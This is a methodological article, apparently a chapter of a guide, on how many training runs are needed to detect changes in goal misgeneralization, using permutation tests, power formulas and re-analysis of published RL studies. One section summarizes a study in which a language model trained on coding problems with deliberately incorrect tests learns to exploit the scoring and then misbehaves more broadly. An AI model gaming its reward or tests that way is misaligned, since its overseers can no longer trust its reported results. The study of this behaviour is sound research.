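Fisher's exact test compares the number of agents classified as pursuing the proxy in each arm. Suppose four of five control agents pursue the proxy and none of the five agents trained with the intervention do. If the intervention has no effect, the same four runs would have produced proxy-pursuing agents in either arm. There are 210 ways to choose four runs out of ten. All four are in the control arm in 5 of these, and all four are in the intervention arm in another 5. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/210, or 0.048.

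The exact permutation test applies the same idea to the rates. The researcher lists every way of dividing the runs into two arms of the original sizes and calculates the difference in average rate for each. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022) emphasize in *Analyzing nested experimental designs* that shuffling has to happen at the level that received the treatment, so the researcher must move whole runs between arms, not single episodes.

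The test doesn't assume any particular shape for the data. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) explains that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed for any fixed number of runs if the two arms have identical score distributions. If they only have the same average, the guarantee is approximate and needs larger samples. Strictly, a significant result therefore shows that the intervention changed the distribution of rates, but not necessarily the average.

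With few runs there are few ways to divide them, which limits how small the p-value can be.

| Runs per arm | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per arm, even a perfect result of 3/3 against 0/3 can't reach p < 0.05. Five runs per arm can, but only with at most one exception to the perfect pattern. The p-value is 0.008 for 5/5 against 0/5, 0.048 for 4/5 against 0/5, and 0.21 for 4/5 against 1/5, so a single agent can determine whether the result is significant.

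These small samples are common. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers at ICML 2022, a major machine-learning conference. Of the 18 that used MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

A one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, halves the smallest possible p-value, but it is hard to justify when an intervention might plausibly make the problem worse. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses one to compare methods for training safer simulated racing agents, and states that the p-value can't go below 0.05 with three seeds per arm. The paper also reports that the rate of very costly episodes fell from 41% to 26%, with a 95% interval for the change of −26 to −5 percentage points. The stated sample size for that interval is 100 episodes, but those episodes came from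 five training runs.

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm because of false alarms. This seems to contradict the guarantee, probably because of how they implemented the test. A correct p-value can't be below 0.33 with two runs per arm, yet a small difference came out significant in 30% of their samples. With three runs per arm, it did so in 12%. These rates are close to 1/3 and 1/10, the chances that the real division of runs between the arms is the most extreme one. That would happen if their code left out the real division when counting the divisions at least as extreme as it.

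Testing several interventions tightens the limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A perfect result with five runs per arm stays significant for up to six comparisons, but with four runs per arm it is significant for only one.

### Bootstraps and mixed models

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, a hierarchical bootstrap has four steps.

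1. Draw runs at random from each arm, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original arm. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn run, draw episodes from that run in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the arms' average rates.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of diagnostic tests in pigs, compares this method with a cluster bootstrap, which omits the second step. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the two give almost the same answer. The measured rates already include the random variation from the test episodes, so resampling the runs is enough.

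Either version can be overconfident with few runs, because it can only reuse the agents the experimenter happened to train. Suppose all five control agents choose the proxy 90% of the time. In the other arm, two agents do the same and three choose it 10% of the time. The bootstrap interval for the reduction runs from 16 to 80 percentage points, which excludes zero, but Fisher's test on the same agents gives p = 0.17. If all the runs in each arm fall in one cluster, the bootstrap interval has almost no width.

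Recommendations for the minimum number of runs vary. Krishnamachari warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than about 8 runs, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) sets the minimum at 20, and Colas and colleagues set it at 50. A comparison with five runs per arm falls below all three minimums.

Kulkarni and colleagues propose combining the two methods by resampling the measurements within each treated unit before each shuffle. In their example with three units per arm, the ordinary permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1, but the combined test gives p = 0.043. Their simulations suggest that it keeps the false positive rate near 5%. With 1,000 episodes per agent, though, resampling shifts each rate by only a percentage point or two, so the finer p-values come from noise in the test and add no evidence about further training runs. Kulkarni and colleagues say the most robust solution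 is to use at least five units per arm.

Mixed models, which include a random effect for each run, are more flexible but easy to misuse. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found in simulations that these models gave too many false positives even with 70 clusters, unless researchers used a small-sample correction. Nugent and Kleinman (2021) note in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* that both standard ways of getting a p-value from such a model can have the wrong error rate in small trials. Thompson and colleagues recommend a restricted pseudo-likelihood fit, which corrects for the small number of clusters, and a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus two. Ten runs would give eight degrees of freedom, the same as in an ordinary t-test on ten rates.

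Log-odds are infinite for an agent that never chooses the proxy, so researchers often add half an event and half a non-event to each cluster. With this correction, the log-odds gap between an agent that chooses the proxy in 0 of 1,000 episodes and one that chooses it in 10 is as large as the gap between agents that choose it 10% and 70% of the time. Few experimenters would consider those differences equally important, which is a good reason to compare the raw rates instead.

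### A Bayesian analysis of the counts

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each adoption rate is before the experiment, and updates it with the results. In the simplest beta-binomial version, every adoption rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. If x of R runs produce proxy-pursuing agents, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + R − x). This beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single adoption rate, whereas the one in the earlier beta-binomial model described differences between agents.

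The table compares two priors. The first treats the adoption rates in the two arms as unrelated. The second assigns a 50% chance that the intervention does nothing, so both arms share one unknown rate, and a 50% chance that the rates are unrelated.

| Control against intervention | Fisher's p-value | Chance that the intervention lowers adoption (first prior) | Chance that it does nothing (second prior) |
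|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 against 0/3 | 0.10 | 98.6% | 10% |
| 5/5 against 0/5 | 0.008 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 4/5 against 0/5 | 0.048 | 99.2% | 7% |
| 4/5 against 1/5 | 0.21 | 96.0% | 25% |

A Bayesian analysis has no smallest attainable p-value, so it can show how suggestive a result is even with three runs per arm. But the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. With 4/5 against 1/5, one prior gives a 96% chance of an improvement, while another gives a 25% chance of no effect at all. The second prior is more realistic for a new remedy, since many remedies don't work. Researchers should state their prior and show the result under at least one other.

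### "Shallow Beliefs" analysed by run

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports both an episode-level and a run-level analysis of the same experiment. The experiment concerned reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. An existing remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during this training that exploiting the flaws is acceptable, which can stop the wider misbehaviour. The researchers asked whether training a model beforehand on documents with the same message would also work.

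They generated about 56,000 documents and used them to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They then trained both the fine-tuned model and the original with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which taught the models to exploit the scoring. They did four reinforcement learning runs per condition for the fine-tuned model and five for the original. They scored each finished model's misalignment as the average of ten measures of harmful or deceptive behaviour.

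The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking, but they did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those not trained on them. Inoculation prompting worked in the original model.

The error bars in the main figure are bootstrap intervals over evaluation samples pooled from all the runs in a condition. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that these intervals can understate the variation between runs, so they reduce each run to one score, plot every run as a dot, calculate intervals across runs and use exact permutation tests.

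The document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the runs without documents or inoculation prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. The comparison with inoculation-prompted runs gives the same value. This is the smallest p-value the design allows, so a wider gap between the groups could not have lowered it. The individual scores are more informative. The lowest document-trained run scored only 0.01 above the highest run without documents or inoculation prompts.

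The document-trained model already scored badly on one evaluation before reinforcement learning. Without that evaluation, the p-values are 0.016 and 0.024 (2 and 3 of the 126 divisions). A Bonferroni correction for two comparisons raises them to 0.032 and 0.048, so both remain below 0.05, the second only narrowly. With the same evaluation excluded, reinforcement learning raised the document-trained model's score from 0.298 to 0.432 and the original model's from 0.265 to 0.298, so most of the final difference arose during reinforcement learning.

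Jose and Stastny appear to have done the document training once and started all four runs from the resulting model. If so, the permutation test accounts for random variation in reinforcement learning but not in the document training, which was the intervention. Repeating the document training might have produced a model that responded differently. The result is good evidence about that one document-trained model but weaker evidence about the method.

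### Selective reporting

All of these tests assume that the researchers report every run they planned. Suppose half of all runs produce an agent with the intended goal, and a researcher trains six agents but reports only the best three. All three reported agents will have the intended goal about two times out of three. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the seeds in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

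Choosing the best of several agents can also be a legitimate part of a training method. The experimenter then has to apply the same selection rule in both arms and test the chosen agents on levels not used in the selection. If the rule is to train three agents and keep the best, each replicate consists of three runs, so five replicates require 15 runs per arm.

Discarding failed runs can bias a comparison too. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write down the exclusion rule before running the experiment, never to exclude a run because of its result, and to report how many runs they dropped. If the exclusions noticeably change the main figure, researchers should show it with and without the excluded runs. It is reasonable to exclude a run that crashed because of faulty hardware, but a run in which the agent never learned the game should be counted, because that failure is an outcome of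 training.

Restricting the analysis to runs that learned a certain behaviour also changes what it measures. Jose and Stastny compared models that had learned to exploit the tests, which the document-trained model learned to do more reliably than the original. Their comparison shows how misaligned models become when they learn this behaviour. To measure the documents' overall effect, a developer would also have to count the runs that never learned to exploit anything.

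Adding runs until the result is significant makes a false alarm more likely. With normally distributed data, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) sensibly recommends matching the number of runs to the variation observed. To do this safely, researchers can estimate the variation from pilot runs that they leave out of the final test, or plan the repeated tests in advance.

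Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop for planned repeated testing. Researchers choose the batch size and the maximum number of batches, K, before they start, then run a permutation test after each batch. Each test uses 1/K of the total allowed error, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. With six batches of five runs per arm, each test has a threshold of 0.0083. The smallest possible p-value after the first batch is 0.0079, so the experiment can stop there only if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other. In one of Mathieu and colleagues' comparisons of standard learning algorithms, five runs each were enough. In another, they used all 30 runs and still found no difference.

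### What to report

The most useful figure shows every run as a point, with the arms side by side. Readers can then see clusters, mixed agents and outliers that an average would hide, and can repeat the test themselves. The text or a table should report how many runs were started, how many were excluded, and how many produced agents that were incompetent, pursued the proxy or pursued the intended goal. It should also give the cut-off and the number of episodes per agent.

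The confidence interval should reflect variation between runs and describe the difference between the arms, since readers often misjudge two separate intervals. For example, if models adopt the proxy goal in 5/5 runs in one arm and 0/5 in the other, the exact 95% intervals for the adoption rates are 48% to 100% and 0% to 52%. These overlap slightly, although Fisher's test gives p = 0.008. Five clean runs also don't show that an intervention eliminated the proxy goal, because the true adoption rate could still be as high as about one half.

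## How many training runs are needed to detect a change in proxy adoption

Suppose an intervention cuts the share of training runs that adopt the proxy from 80% to 40%, and an experimenter tests it with five runs per arm. Fisher's exact test will reach p < 0.05 in only about 14% of such experiments, and the intervention will seem to have failed in the rest.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Power increases with the size of the difference and the number of training runs, and decreases when runs vary more or the significance threshold is stricter. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real difference of that size one time in five.

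Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With five runs per arm, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the split between arms is perfect or has a single exception. Every experiment that detects the fall therefore shows a drop of at least 80 percentage points, when the true fall is 40. A reader who sees only these experiments will think the remedy works at least twice as well as it does.

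### A formula for two proportions

Let p1 be the adoption rate without the intervention and p2 the rate with it, and let each arm have n runs. Each run either produces a proxy-pursuing agent or doesn't, so its outcome has variance p(1 − p). The standard error of the measured difference between the arms is therefore:

SE = √{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This threshold is z_α/2. The measured difference scatters around the true one, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would succeed only half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This second number is z_β. Setting p1 − p2 equal to (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE and solving for n gives:

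runs per arm = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For 5% significance and 80% power, the first factor is about 7.85. For 90% power it is about 10.5, which means a third more runs.

| Change in adoption rate | Runs per arm from the formula | Runs per arm for Fisher's exact test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 28 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 72 |
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 66 |
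| 20% to 10% | 197 | 219 |
| 5% to 1% | 282 | 333 |

The last column includes a standard continuity correction because the number of runs that adopt the proxy is always a whole number. Without the correction, the experiment would have less power than planned. With 20 runs per arm, Fisher's test detects a fall in proxy adoption from 80% to 40% only about 65% of the time, and with 10 runs per arm, only about 25% of the time.

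Exact tests need more runs because their p-values can take only certain values. Fisher's test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but with few runs the actual rate is often far below that, which reduces the test's power. If a remedy has no effect and adoption stays at 50%, a test with five runs in each arm gives a false alarm only 2% of the time.

The formula fails for very large effects. For a fall from 90% to 10%, it gives a sample size of three runs per arm, but with three runs per arm even a perfect split is not significant. Fisher's test has 74% power to detect this fall with five runs per arm, 66% with six and 84% with seven. Power drops at six because a significant result still allows at most one run to depart from a perfect split, and the two added runs create more chances for a departure. With seven runs per arm, two can depart.

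All these numbers assume that the experimenter classifies every agent correctly. If 5% of agents of each type are misclassified, a fall from 80% to 40% looks like a fall from 77% to 41%, and the formula gives 26 runs instead of 20.

### When no run produces the proxy goal

An experimenter may train n agents with an intervention and find that none pursues the proxy. If the true adoption rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for larger n.

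| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the adoption rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are one-sided bounds. The earlier figure of 52% for five clean runs comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the allowed error equally between its two ends.

The bound also applies only to proxy-pursuing agents that the test can detect, and the red-line test failed to reveal most of the differences between the maze agents. If a test detects four in five proxy-pursuing agents, five clean runs are compatible with an adoption rate of up to 56%.

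Runs without proxy adoption are weak evidence that an intervention works unless adoption was high without it. If one run in five produces a proxy-pursuing agent without the intervention, ten runs with an ineffective intervention will all produce none 11% of the time. Even a result of three proxy-pursuing agents in ten control runs and none in ten treated runs gives p = 0.21.

Rare outcomes require even more runs. If an outcome occurs in one run out of 512, an experimenter needs about 1,530 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An experiment with 512 runs, like the largest maze experiment, has a 63% chance. Showing that an intervention halves that rate would take about 24,000 runs per arm. For failures this rare, experimenters will have to rely on something other than counting runs, such as an understanding of how the failure arises.

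### False alarms and missed effects in reinforcement learning

Researchers who compare reinforcement learning algorithms have faced the same problem with average scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test between the groups, averaged over the whole course of training, gave p = 0.0016, so anyone who thought the groups were two different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

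One such split shows that this can happen, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* estimates the frequency from 42 runs of a single algorithm by repeatedly drawing two random groups and testing for a difference. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test gave a false alarm around 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test a little more than 5%. So a sensible test on whole runs mostly controls false alarms, and the bigger risk with five runs is missing a real effect.

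The same tutorial gives an example of that danger. Two variants of an algorithm differed by 1,382 points over five runs each, with p = 0.1. A power calculation showed that five runs per variant would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, p fell to 0.0037. The calculation assumed the true difference equalled the one seen in the first five runs, which is risky because that estimate is very noisy. Krishnamachari advises planning for the smallest improvement that would matter.

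Colas and colleagues found in simulations that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 100 runs per algorithm. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 20, and a difference of two takes between five and ten. In their real training runs, the two algorithms differed by 0.93 standard deviations, and tests of the mean needed 10 to 15 runs.

For language models, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, does the calculation with the standard formula for averages, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference to detect:

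runs per arm = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 2σ² / Δ²

With σ at 0.05, or 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field rest on fewer runs than this calculation requires, and warns that σ should measure only the spread between independent runs.

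None of this work supports using the same number of runs for every experiment. Henderson and colleagues decline to recommend a number. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends 15 runs for a maze task, but Mathieu and colleagues note that other environments will need a different number.

### Planning from a small pilot

The formula for averages requires σ, which experimenters usually estimate from a few pilot runs. An estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average, but it can easily be 40% too low. In one example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, an error of that size would lead the experimenter to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. The tutorial recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many experiments have in total.

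*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, used six runs per setting to estimate how many seeds it would take to detect a given difference in how well the models serve different groups of speakers. The estimates ranged from one to 94. The researchers call them accurate only to an order of magnitude and read the 94 as "more than anyone will train". For one measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when the training set grew from 460 to 960 hours, so it isn't safe to borrow a seed count from a similar experiment.

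A pilot can also miss the variation entirely. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that AI agents store for themselves, the variance between seeds looked close to zero with three seeds, but 44 seeds showed that it was not.

### Why outcomes in two clusters need a different calculation

Verma's σ of 5 points describes scores on ordinary tasks. In the example where half the agents have a rate of 90% and half have a rate of 10%, σ is 40 points, so detecting a 5-point change in the average rate would take about 1,000 runs per arm instead of 16.

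Putting the larger σ into the formula is not enough, because an intervention that moves runs from one cluster to the other also changes σ. Suppose the control procedure produces a proxy-pursuing agent in 95% of runs, and the experimenter hopes to reduce this to 50%. A pilot of the control procedure would show little variation. Using the pilot's variance for both arms gives four runs per arm, but using the correct variance for each arm gives 12. If the pilot runs all happen to fall in one cluster, the estimated σ will be tiny and the formula will give a fraction of one run.

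In simulations by Colas and colleagues with 20 runs per algorithm and a difference of one standard deviation, Welch's test had 87% power for two-peaked scores and 86% for normal ones. These figures may not apply to interventions on goals, because the simulations modelled an improvement by shifting the whole distribution, which moved both peaks. An intervention on goals may leave both peaks where they are and change only how many runs land in each. Henderson and colleagues suggest a method with the same weakness, which multiplies every score in a sample by 1.25 and uses a bootstrap to estimate how often a test would detect the change. Applied to proxy-choice rates, a uniform 25% reduction would turn agents at 90% into agents at 67.5%. The training procedure may never produce agents with that rate.

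The formula for proportions is better for planning when outcomes are clustered. It also gives an upper limit on the number of runs without a pilot, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25. For a difference of d between the adoption rates, the limit is 3.92 × (1/d² − 1) runs per arm, whatever the starting rate. Before the correction for exact tests, that is 21 runs for a 40-point difference, 95 for 20 points and 389 for 10 points.

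Experimenters can use simulation to estimate power in the cases in between, where agents form loose clusters or some have no firm preference. They choose a plausible distribution of proxy-choice rates for each arm, draw the planned number of runs from each, apply the planned test and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power. This is worth doing for several distributions, including a pessimistic one.

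### Using rates instead of classifications

Comparing rates can also take far fewer runs than classifying each agent by a cut-off when agents differ by degree. Suppose the rates in the control arm are spread around 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the intervention moves them to around 60%. Comparing the rates takes about seven runs per arm. With a cut-off of 50%, nearly all the control agents and 84% of the intervention agents count as pursuing the proxy, and detecting that difference takes about 48 runs per arm.

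Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured a similar penalty in *Memory or a Clock?*. He trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without on a task where the agent sees only part of a small grid and has to pick up a red ball. Detecting a 10-point gap in the success rate would take 11 matched pairs of runs, compared with 93 pairs for a 10-point gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task.

Those two gaps are different effects, since a small rise in success could push many runs over the threshold. But much of the penalty came from avoidable noise. A run counted as having acquired the task if it reached a threshold, usually 75% success, in two consecutive tests on just 32 maps. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random actions, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and 76% of the variance in the verdict came from the test. Three evaluations per agent would cut the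 requirement from 93 pairs to 46. A goal misgeneralization test with 1,000 levels has far less of this noise, except for agents near the cut-off.

The gain from using rates rather than counts depends on the intervention shifting agents' rates by degree. Suppose every agent has a rate of either 90% or 10%, and the intervention reduces the share of agents at 90% from 80% to 40%. The average rate then falls by 32 points, rather than the 40 points by which the share falls, but the standard deviations are smaller in the same proportion. The formulas for rates and for counts therefore both give 20 runs per arm.

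### Matched seeds

Experimenters can use the same set of seeds in both arms and analyse the difference within each pair. If r is the correlation between the paired outcomes, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is:

(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) / n

When the two standard deviations are equal, matching multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 50 runs per arm to five. With no correlation, matching leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

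Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes. The intervention let the government pay a universal basic income as well. Over 22 shared seeds, the estimated effect on wealth inequality clearly differed from zero in the matched analysis but not in the unmatched one. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few fiscal regimes the government settles into, and that the basic income only adjusts outcomes within that regime.

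If that explanation is right, matching would be less useful for research on goals. The seed might also determine which goal an agent settles on, but an intervention against the proxy is meant to change that goal. Matching would work best for interventions that leave most agents' goals unchanged.

In neural networks, the effect of a shared seed also tends to disappear after a change far smaller than any real intervention would make. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in training and kept the seed the same. After a long training run, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports the same pattern after changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent.

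In Reveron-Fonseca's results, the success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The published interval for the matched difference, 20.8 to 29.5 points over 30 seeds, also implies a standard deviation of about 12, so matching barely reduced the variation. However, the two arms used different networks, and two arms with the same network would at least start from the same weights.

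Even perfect matching can reduce the number of runs needed only so far when the outcomes are yes or no. Suppose the intervention prevents proxy adoption in half of the runs that would have adopted the proxy and never causes a run to adopt it. The adoption rate then falls from 80% to 40%. With perfect matching, the outcomes within pairs are as strongly correlated as those rates allow, but the correlation is only 0.41 because half of the control agents that pursue the proxy have partners that don't. The formula then gives 12 pairs instead of 20 runs per arm, so matching saves at most 40% of the runs.

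Matching can hurt in very small experiments. The exact test for matched pairs compares the observed result with the results from every possible combination of signs for the differences. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.0625, while five unmatched runs per arm can reach 0.008. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) made six comparisons of training methods with three matched pairs each. The smallest effects that a one-sided t-test would detect with 80% power ranged from 8 to 36 points across the comparisons, and from 19 to 90 points after a correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling the test tasks from all three seeds would have suggested that effects of about 7 points were detectable.

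Matching might help more when an intervention starts late. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably send it in a different direction, but that this sensitivity fades quickly. Experimenters could train one agent part of the way, copy it, and continue training one copy with the intervention and one without. The copies would probably stay more alike than two runs that share only a seed. But if the agent has already adopted the proxy by then, the experiment tests whether the intervention can reverse that adoption rather than prevent it.

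An experimenter can check whether matching helps by running about ten pairs and calculating s, the standard deviation of the differences. Krishnamachari's rule for 80% power then gives n ≈ 8/(Δ/s)² pairs. Since reusing seeds takes no extra work, it makes sense to do it with ten or more runs per arm, but not to plan a smaller experiment in the hope that matching will help.

### Cheaper runs

Smaller environments make large numbers of runs practical, though they don't reduce the number needed. The 56 runs needed to detect a fall from 80% to 40% with Fisher's test would take about 1,700 GPU-hours at the 30 hours per run of the original CoinRun experiments, but about 37 GPU-hours at the 40 minutes per run of the simplified mazes. Reveron-Fonseca trained and re-evaluated 60 small agents in about 6.5 hours on a laptop.

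The saving from using a small environment is only useful if the intervention works the same way in larger ones, which experiments in the small environment can't test. A reasonable compromise is to measure the effect precisely in a small environment, then use a few runs in a larger one to check whether the effect is in the same direction.

Experimenters can also reduce the number of runs they need by choosing a setting in which most runs adopt the proxy. Halving an adoption rate of 80% takes 28 runs per arm to detect, while halving one of 20% takes 219. This comparison assumes that the same intervention would halve both rates. It might not, if the few runs that adopt the proxy under mild conditions are the hardest to change.

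### Stopping early

Planned repeated testing, as in AdaStop, can reduce the number of runs needed. On a simulated hopping robot, ten runs per algorithm, out of a planned maximum of 30, were enough to distinguish one standard algorithm from two others.

The savings depend on the effect being large. If each agent either pursues the proxy or doesn't, AdaStop can stop after its first five runs per arm only when the two arms separate completely. That happens in about 2.5% of experiments when proxy adoption falls from 80% to 40%, and in 60% when it falls from 95% to 5%. The experimenter must still be able to carry out the maximum number of runs. Mathieu and colleagues don't claim that their test is optimal, and they say its power needs more theoretical work.

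Stopping a hopeless experiment is simpler. With five runs per arm, Fisher's test can't show a significant benefit from the remedy once two runs have departed from the perfect pattern, in which every control run adopts the proxy and no treated run does. The experimenter can stop there without raising the false-alarm rate, but the estimate of the effect will be rougher.

### Earlier runs as evidence

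If many earlier runs have already established that the control procedure has an adoption rate of 80%, the experimenter may need new runs only for the intervention. An exact test of 12 new runs against that known rate has 84% power to detect a fall to 40%, whereas an experiment with two new arms would need 56 runs in total.

This assumes that nothing else has changed since the earlier runs. Verma describes a result that could not be reproduced because a software library update had changed it. The difference could easily have been mistaken for variation between seeds. A few new control runs provide some protection, but they would reveal only a large change.

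A Bayesian analysis can give old runs partial weight. If 16 of 20 earlier control runs adopted the proxy, a uniform prior updates to a Beta(17, 5) distribution for the adoption rate in control runs. An experimenter who only half trusts the old runs can count them as 8 of 10, which gives Beta(9, 3). The weight is a judgement, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing the new results.

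## What published reinforcement learning studies show when runs are counted

Most published demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in games involve far more episodes than agents. One well-tested agent is enough to show that the failure can happen, but researchers have also drawn conclusions about training methods from the same experiments. Those conclusions depend on how many agents each result is based on, which is sometimes hard to find out.

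### The first demonstrations

In the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the agent went for the yellow gem instead of the red line in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Their wording suggests that a single agent produced all 102. If so, the 95% confidence interval for that agent's preference is about 82% to 94%, and it doesn't account for differences between agents.

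Langosco and colleagues give evidence about other runs in only one sentence. In the conference version of the paper, they write that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten random seeds, but in the final version they write only "multiple". They don't give a rate for each seed or explain what would have counted as inconsistent. If all ten agents pursued the proxy, the procedure's adoption rate is probably at least 74%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound of 26% after ten clean runs. In the later replication with 100 agents, most also strongly preferred the gem to the red line, which agrees with this estimate.

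In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The training algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies.

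A result of 114 out of 114 puts this agent's rate above about 97%, but another run might have produced an agent that stops at the wall. The usual CoinRun test would not reveal the difference, because both agents would miss the coin and reach the end of the level. Ten seeds can therefore give similar results on that test and still produce agents that behave differently at the wall. Langosco and colleagues don't state how many agents took the wall test. The error bars on the critic's estimates are bootstrap intervals for averages over 950 images, so they reflect variation across images but not across runs. The conclusion that actors and critics have different inductive biases is about the training algorithm, so testing it requires several agents.

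### Random coins in training

The same paper contains the most influential result about a remedy. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin up to about 20%. Goal misgeneralization fell sharply at only 2% and fell further with more randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later cited this as showing that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

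The paper doesn't give the number of agents behind each point on the curve. If there was one agent at 2%, and it went for the coin while all ten agents trained without random coins ignored it, the exact permutation test would give p = 1/11, or about 0.09, because there are only 11 ways to choose which run is at 2%.

The neighbouring points on the published curve are good evidence that some randomization helps, even if each point is a single agent. If five agents trained with five different shares of random coins had all gone for the coin, comparing them with the ten others would give p = 1/3,003. That comparison doesn't show that 2% is reliably enough, because only the runs at 2% test that directly.

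Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The paper doesn't state how many agents were trained at each size. The overall trend is believable because it draws on many sizes, but a bump or plateau at one size could be due to the random seed.

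Even the agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Every agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin, or one or two may have been strongly attracted while the rest ignored it. We would need each agent's miss rate to know which.

### Shields, trees and a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys the next monster that touches the agent. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around and shields are valuable, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields instead of apples.

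The published curves are averages over 100 episodes, and the main text discusses one agent for each training length. The agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step episodes, and both collected shields at about the rate of a random agent once the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues conclude that more diverse training fixes the problem. The close match between two separately trained agents is some evidence that longer episodes produce the intended behaviour fairly consistently. The behaviour of the agent trained on short episodes fell between the two goals, and testing it on more episodes cannot show whether other agents trained the same way would do the same.

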